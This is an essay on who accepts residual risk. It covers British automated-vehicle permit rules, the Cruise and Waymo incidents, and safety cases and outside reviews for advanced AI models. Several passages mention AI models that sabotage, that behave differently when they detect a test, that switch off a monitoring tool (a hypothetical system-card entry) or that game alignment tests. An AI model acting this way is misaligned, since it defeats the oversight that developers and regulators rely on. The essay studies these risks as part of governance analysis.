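British passenger permits have been available since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw one without the holder's consent. In the draft of *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*, the grounds include:

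- a breach of a permit condition;
- a serious or repeated traffic infraction, or similar infractions by several vehicles;
- a material statement in the application that was false, even if the applicant didn't know it;
- a material change in the circumstances behind the original decision;
- a reasonable belief that there are serious safety concerns about a vehicle, or that it has caused or will cause unacceptable delay to emergency workers.

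Before suspending or varying a permit, the Secretary of State must normally give a notice with reasons to the permit holder and any local authority whose consent the service needed, and consider their replies. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Secretary of State can suspend or temporarily vary the permit at once and consider replies afterwards.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) reports that 81% of those who answered a consultation question on the urgent procedure agreed with it. One developer warned that an immediate restriction could threaten a company's survival, and asked for a definition of "urgent", a rapid review and a right of appeal to a court. A local authority wanted councils and the police to be able to stop a service themselves. The government kept its proposed approach. A company that objects can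 ask DVSA, the agency that made the decision, to review it internally.

Leaving "urgent" undefined makes sense because nobody can list every emergency in advance. The lack of a review deadline is harder to defend, because the draft requires the Secretary of State to consider replies "as soon as reasonably practicable", which could leave a company with a 12-month permit waiting for much of that time. A fixed deadline for the first review would not delay the initial suspension.

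When the 2024 Act is fully in force, the Secretary of State will have similar powers over the vehicle's authorisation. They will be able to act after a single traffic infraction, and to suspend the authorisation on suspicion while they investigate. If a regulator had to prove a fault first, it would often have to leave the vehicles running until it understood what was wrong.

### Cruise in San Francisco

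On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

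Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. A safety case could have contained sound evidence that the taxi pulled over reliably and still not have covered the danger of pulling over with a person underneath.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later reported that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had connection problems, and that they had not described the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that staff meant to deceive, but it criticised their judgement and their hostile attitude to regulators.

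On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public deployment and for testing without a safety driver. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States, then recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business that December.

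A 24-hour deadline would not have prevented the dispute, because Cruise spoke to the DMV within a day and the regulator still lacked a complete account. The British guidance partly addresses this by saying that a company reporting an incident should give the agencies all relevant data and documents. The agencies could also ask for the recording from before the crash until staff recover the vehicle, so they don't have to rely on a presentation.

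The second ground for suspension had consequences beyond a single permit, because a regulator that doubts a company's account of one crash also has to doubt its other evidence, including the parts of the safety case that the regulator accepted without verifying.

### Waymo and the school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo after a video showed one of its taxis driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles in about three months. At least five came after Waymo had told the district about software changes meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo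 kept operating during those times.

In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a software update that Waymo had already installed, and the service continued. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026, after further incidents in Austin.

Regulators had reasons to treat Waymo less severely than Cruise. The reported passes had injured nobody, the fault affected only one situation, and Waymo had much stronger evidence of good overall safety. But a good overall record does not protect a child crossing in front of a bus, and the failed repair should have made everyone more cautious about the next one. A temporary restriction near buses at school times would have protected children while leaving most of the service running.

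The British draft regulations would allow that response, because similar infractions by several vehicles are a ground for varying a permit, whereas the Austin district could only ask for it. California's DMV also saw a need for something between a warning and a full suspension, and in April 2025 it proposed powers to restrict, for example, fleet size and operating area.

Frequent violations make a repair easy to test. At about one and a half illegal passes a week, an unrepaired fleet would have only about a 5% chance of going two school weeks without one, so two weeks without a violation would be fairly good evidence that the update had worked in Austin. If a fault kills someone only once in several years, two weeks without a death would be almost no evidence that it had been fixed.

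### Which software updates need a new decision

A review of a software update can focus on what the update affects, but the company can't judge that by the apparent size of the change. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, warned the rail industry in 2024 that even seemingly minor software changes can affect safety. Changing one number in the shuttle's code could double the time it waits before braking.

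Under the British pilot scheme, the VCA decides case by case which modifications operators must report before making them. It may ask for periodic notice of lesser changes. Passenger permit holders must give advance notice of any change that may require a variation to the permit, generally one that would have materially affected the original decision. If a change goes beyond the permit's agreed scope and conditions, the permit is no longer valid.

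For the shuttle, these principles might work as follows.

| Change | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New text on the passenger screen | The engineering team, with a record | No safety claim depends on it, once tests show it can't slow the driving software |
| A lower speed beside parked cars | The duty holder | It reduces a known risk, though someone should check for new ones, such as impatient drivers overtaking |
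| A retrained detection model | The duty holder after an independent review, with advance notice to the VCA | The old track trials no longer describe the system |
| Running at night or on the station road | The duty holder and the regulator | The original decision did not cover it |

A retrained model is hard to review because its behaviour can change anywhere, including in situations the engineers weren't trying to improve. The company could replay 10,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians through the old and new versions. Suppose the new model does better in 60 and worse in 12. If all 12 involve people carrying umbrellas, the company has made the shuttle more dangerous on wet days, despite the better overall result. The duty holder needs to see those 12 encounters as well as the total.

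Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the risk by 3%, the last version is 34% riskier than the first, even though no single update seemed to need a review. The company should compare each new version with both the previous one and the one the duty holder last formally accepted. Similarly, the 2024 Act lets the Secretary of State vary an authorisation only into a form that could be granted as a new one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group has left the thresholds for system updates to future work.

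Urgent repairs are the hardest case for these rules. If an attacker finds a way to disable the shuttle's brakes, waiting three weeks for a review would be dangerous, but so would installing a hurried patch on a vehicle carrying passengers. The duty holder can avoid both dangers by stopping the service, which it can do without permission, and restarting it once an independent reviewer has checked the patch. That is easy enough for one campus shuttle, but suddenly stopping thousands of taxis in a city could strand passengers and block roads, so the operator needs a tested plan for taking the fleet out of service.

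## Who accepts the residual risk of advanced AI models?

The person responsible for the campus shuttle knows which software it runs and where it drives, and can stop it at any time. Suppose the shuttle company also rents a general AI model and uses it as an agent, meaning that it carries out long tasks by itself, such as planning repairs, ordering parts and editing the booking system's code. Banks and hospitals use the same model, and its developer may be using it to help build its next model. The shuttle company can take responsibility for the tasks it gives the agent, but somebody else has to decide whether the model should be in use at all.

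Developers have begun to use safety cases and risk reports to support the decision whether to accept residual risk. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was an early example, and outside reviewers found large gaps in it.

### Where the method fits badly

A vehicle's safety case starts from its operational design domain. A general model has no fixed domain, because users keep giving it new tasks and connecting it to new tools. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three further difficulties. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. They often have no agreed correct answer to test it against, so they argue that it is no worse than whatever people used before, which may never have been certified either. And the company that uses a model may not control it. If a shuttle company rents a model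 and the developer updates it, the company's safety case no longer describes the model in use.

Accident statistics are missing too. If a developer checks a million of an agent's tasks and finds no attempted sabotage, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. At 100 million tasks a month, that still allows up to 300 attempts a month. The calculation assumes that the checkers would recognise sabotage and that the model behaves the same way when it detects a test, which models, unlike cars, can sometimes do.

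It is unclear which harms to count. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that one influential proposal covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides this.

They also point out that if one possible outcome is the end of humanity, multiplying likelihood by severity gives an unlimited risk, however small the likelihood. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but ALARP needs a likelihood as well. Take a catastrophe that would kill a million people, a value of £2 million for each death prevented, and a disproportion factor of 10:

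- At a chance of 1 in 10 million a year, the developer should spend up to £2 million a year to remove the risk.
- At a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, it should spend up to £2 billion.

Nobody can currently tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, so the test gives no usable limit. It can still justify cheap measures, such as recording everything an agent does on the company's own computers, because they are worth taking at either probability.

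The last difference is legal. Unlike an offshore operator, an AI developer in most places can go ahead without any regulator's acceptance.

### A duty holder for the model

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice behind it. They want developers to record each residual risk and have a duty holder decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

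Their example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It runs as follows:

1. The training data contain relevant information, and there are too much data to remove all of it.
2. The developer uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. The developer adds training that makes the model reason about safety rules before it answers.
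4. The risk owner decides whether to accept what is left.

The example's last step is weak. Feakins and colleagues have the owner accept the risk of a side effect, that training on people's ratings makes models flatter their users. They don't estimate how many dangerous answers would still get through, which is what an owner would most need to know.

They also object that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and tests confirm only some of its safety. For an AI model, the early decisions might include whether to filter weapons research out of the training data or adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read.

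Feakins and colleagues think developers already accept residual risks implicitly when they publish system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. But a system card can describe a risk that no one has accepted. A proper entry might record, for instance, that the agent switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 40,000 test runs, that the head of internal deployment accepts this risk for coding tasks only, and that the decision lapses if the agent gets access to the training system.

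As in the military, the owner would also need the authority to act on the entry, so a safety researcher who can't delay a launch wouldn't qualify. The chief executive has that authority but also has the strongest commercial reason to find the risk tolerable.

### When is misalignment acceptable?

A model is misaligned if it acts on goals or values other than the ones people intended. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) argues that nobody can prevent this completely, because people disagree about values, values change, and engineers can't encode all their exceptions. Reducing misalignment as far as possible is not enough, because what remains might still be unacceptable. The paper sets three conditions for accepting the remaining misalignment.

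**The risk is limited.** The harm must have credible limits. The assessment covers likelihood and severity, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, what resources the system can use, and whether small risks add up. A fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage, but a low probability does not make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable.

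Whether the risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. People may put up with a technology only because they lack information or alternatives, so their use of it doesn't show that its risks are ethically acceptable.

A decision to accept a risk can be revised if new facts make the risk unacceptable, as happened when hotter summers led to children burning themselves on playground equipment.

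The second condition adds the most to the usual engineering criteria. It means a developer could not justify a risk to the whole public just by showing that its customers had agreed to the terms of service.

van Lier and colleagues wrote about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, and leave systems based on language models to future work. Their method depends on introducing a robot gradually, first in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where staff can watch it and stop the trial, and only later in private homes. A developer can do something similar by giving an agent to its own staff and then to a few customers. But it can't confine the effects to one building, and a company that lets people download a model can't take it back. Such a release largely fails the third condition, because a new judgement would not remove the copies.

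### Who decides now

Developers make the decision themselves. Under the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the chief executive and a designated safety officer had the final say on deployment. Under a framework that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted the same year, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and company leaders decide. OpenAI had also said in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a release. These arrangements are more like Waymo's Safety Board than the military duty-holder system, because nobody has to personally declare that every risk is tolerable.

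Anthropic has disclosed more of its reasoning than most developers. It publishes risk reports and has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to review several of them. Signal and Syntax reports that in April 2026 Anthropic also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body within its governance, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewer.

### What METR saw and concluded

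In its first risk report, in 2025, Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organizations revised their documents as a result.

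Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, after seeing the unredacted report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It also doubted that Anthropic's tests for misalignment were sensitive enough, because the model might have detected that it was being tested. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

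METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record was reasonable evidence for a reviewer in March, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. It is also better evidence about obvious failures than about covert sabotage.

In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate AI research. The concern is that AI could advance its own development faster than people can make it safe. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, although later evidence did. Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR saw some of this material but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

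The latest review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November and covers the August report. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

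The public and private versions of the August report also differed in tone. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. If that estimate had a standard error of 0.2, there would be a 44% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce the chance, but someone who read only the public sentence would not have known that the estimate was so close to 2.

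In all three reviews from 2026, METR accepted that the risk was low but found a fault in how Anthropic had argued or reported it. METR could only publish its criticism, and did so after the models were in use, whereas a safety regulator could have sent the reports back for more work before permitting operation.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders who test only the finished model can miss serious risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. These risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems such as the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, which began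 much earlier in development.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by letting assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI agents) and Goodfire (which analyses the inner workings of models).

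| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Varies: Apollo Research has six staff for four months, and Transluce has six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected material for an agreed task |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
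| Power over a release | None announced | None announced |

In coverage of these agreements, "veto" means the power to block a report. For example, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't block METR's publications. METR also has no power to block Anthropic's models. The other organisations evaluating Anthropic's models have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

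OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. The work is still substantial. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

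Apollo Research will examine four claims that together look much like a safety case: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or it can establish the information another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

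Apollo Research calls its right to explain these limits essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The right helps readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one, but it doesn't give them the missing evidence. After METR reported in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied by letter on 4 December that the company could not supply the omitted information, even to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

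Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also says that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which could disqualify an accountant from auditing those companies. METR disclosed those ties itself and has shown in published criticism that it will disagree with Anthropic. But the objection about authority still holds, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

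Funding raises a similar problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. That is the right position for a duty holder, and it means none of these assessors has accepted any risk on the public's behalf.

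### What governments require or propose

The EU comes closest to regulating the decision to accept residual risk. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Developers can show that they are doing so by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025.

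A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to define in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally uses measurable tiers, such as levels of model capability, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also assign responsibility for managing those risks within the company and send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining its reasoning.

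The code therefore includes an acceptance criterion, a recorded decision and an owner. As with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, though, the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission can ask questions, impose fines and require developers to restrict or withdraw a model, but they can release one without its agreement.

In the United States, the commitments are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).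 Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards. Hiring an auditor also doesn't settle what happens if the auditor objects to a release.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December.

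| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties |

Only the MONITOR Act would require a regulator's acceptance before a model is released, as offshore platforms need before they operate. The other two would let the government intervene, so a model could be released unless the government objected. The SAFE AI Act would give its evaluators the legal standing that METR lacks and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, whereas DeepMind's safety case covered only the following four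 months.

### Should a regulator have to accept the case?

Part of the argument for a regulator is that a company's owners would bear only some of the harm its model caused. If a company worth $500 billion released a model that caused $5 trillion in damage, its owners could lose at most a tenth of that. Even a rational board would therefore take more risk than the public would want. The people exposed have not agreed to the risk and mostly can't avoid it, so the company is poorly placed to accept it for them under van Lier and colleagues' second condition.

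A regulator could also demand evidence. The House of Commons committee had to accept a refusal, but a regulator with the power to block a release would be much better placed to obtain the unredacted report. It could then check whether the public version was fair while keeping trade secrets confidential.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to judge these cases reliably. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. A regulator deciding whether to approve a safety case would rely on much the same uncertain judgement as the developer, probably with fewer experts. Its approval might make the public more confident than the evidence justifies.

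Some critics doubt the safety case itself as well as the regulator. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, has an objection similar to Leveson's and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect such evidence. However, a company that needs approval quickly has an obvious reason to write one that doesn't.

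Approval also takes time. A delay could keep useful models from hospitals and researchers and help competitors in countries without such a rule. If approval applied only to public release, a company could keep using a dangerous model internally, where Apollo Research thinks some of the most severe risks arise.

These objections count more against a formal certificate of safety than against a regulator with power over releases. Uncertainty about the methods is a reason not to declare a model safe or to leave the decision to the company that profits from it. A regulator could begin by requiring a named executive to sign for the residual risk before a model enters wide internal use, and again before release. It could then read the supporting evidence and block the use or release if the evidence did not support the claim. The regulator would have to judge whether the developer's argument was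 sound, but would not have to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. METR's reviews show that outsiders can make that judgment when they have access.
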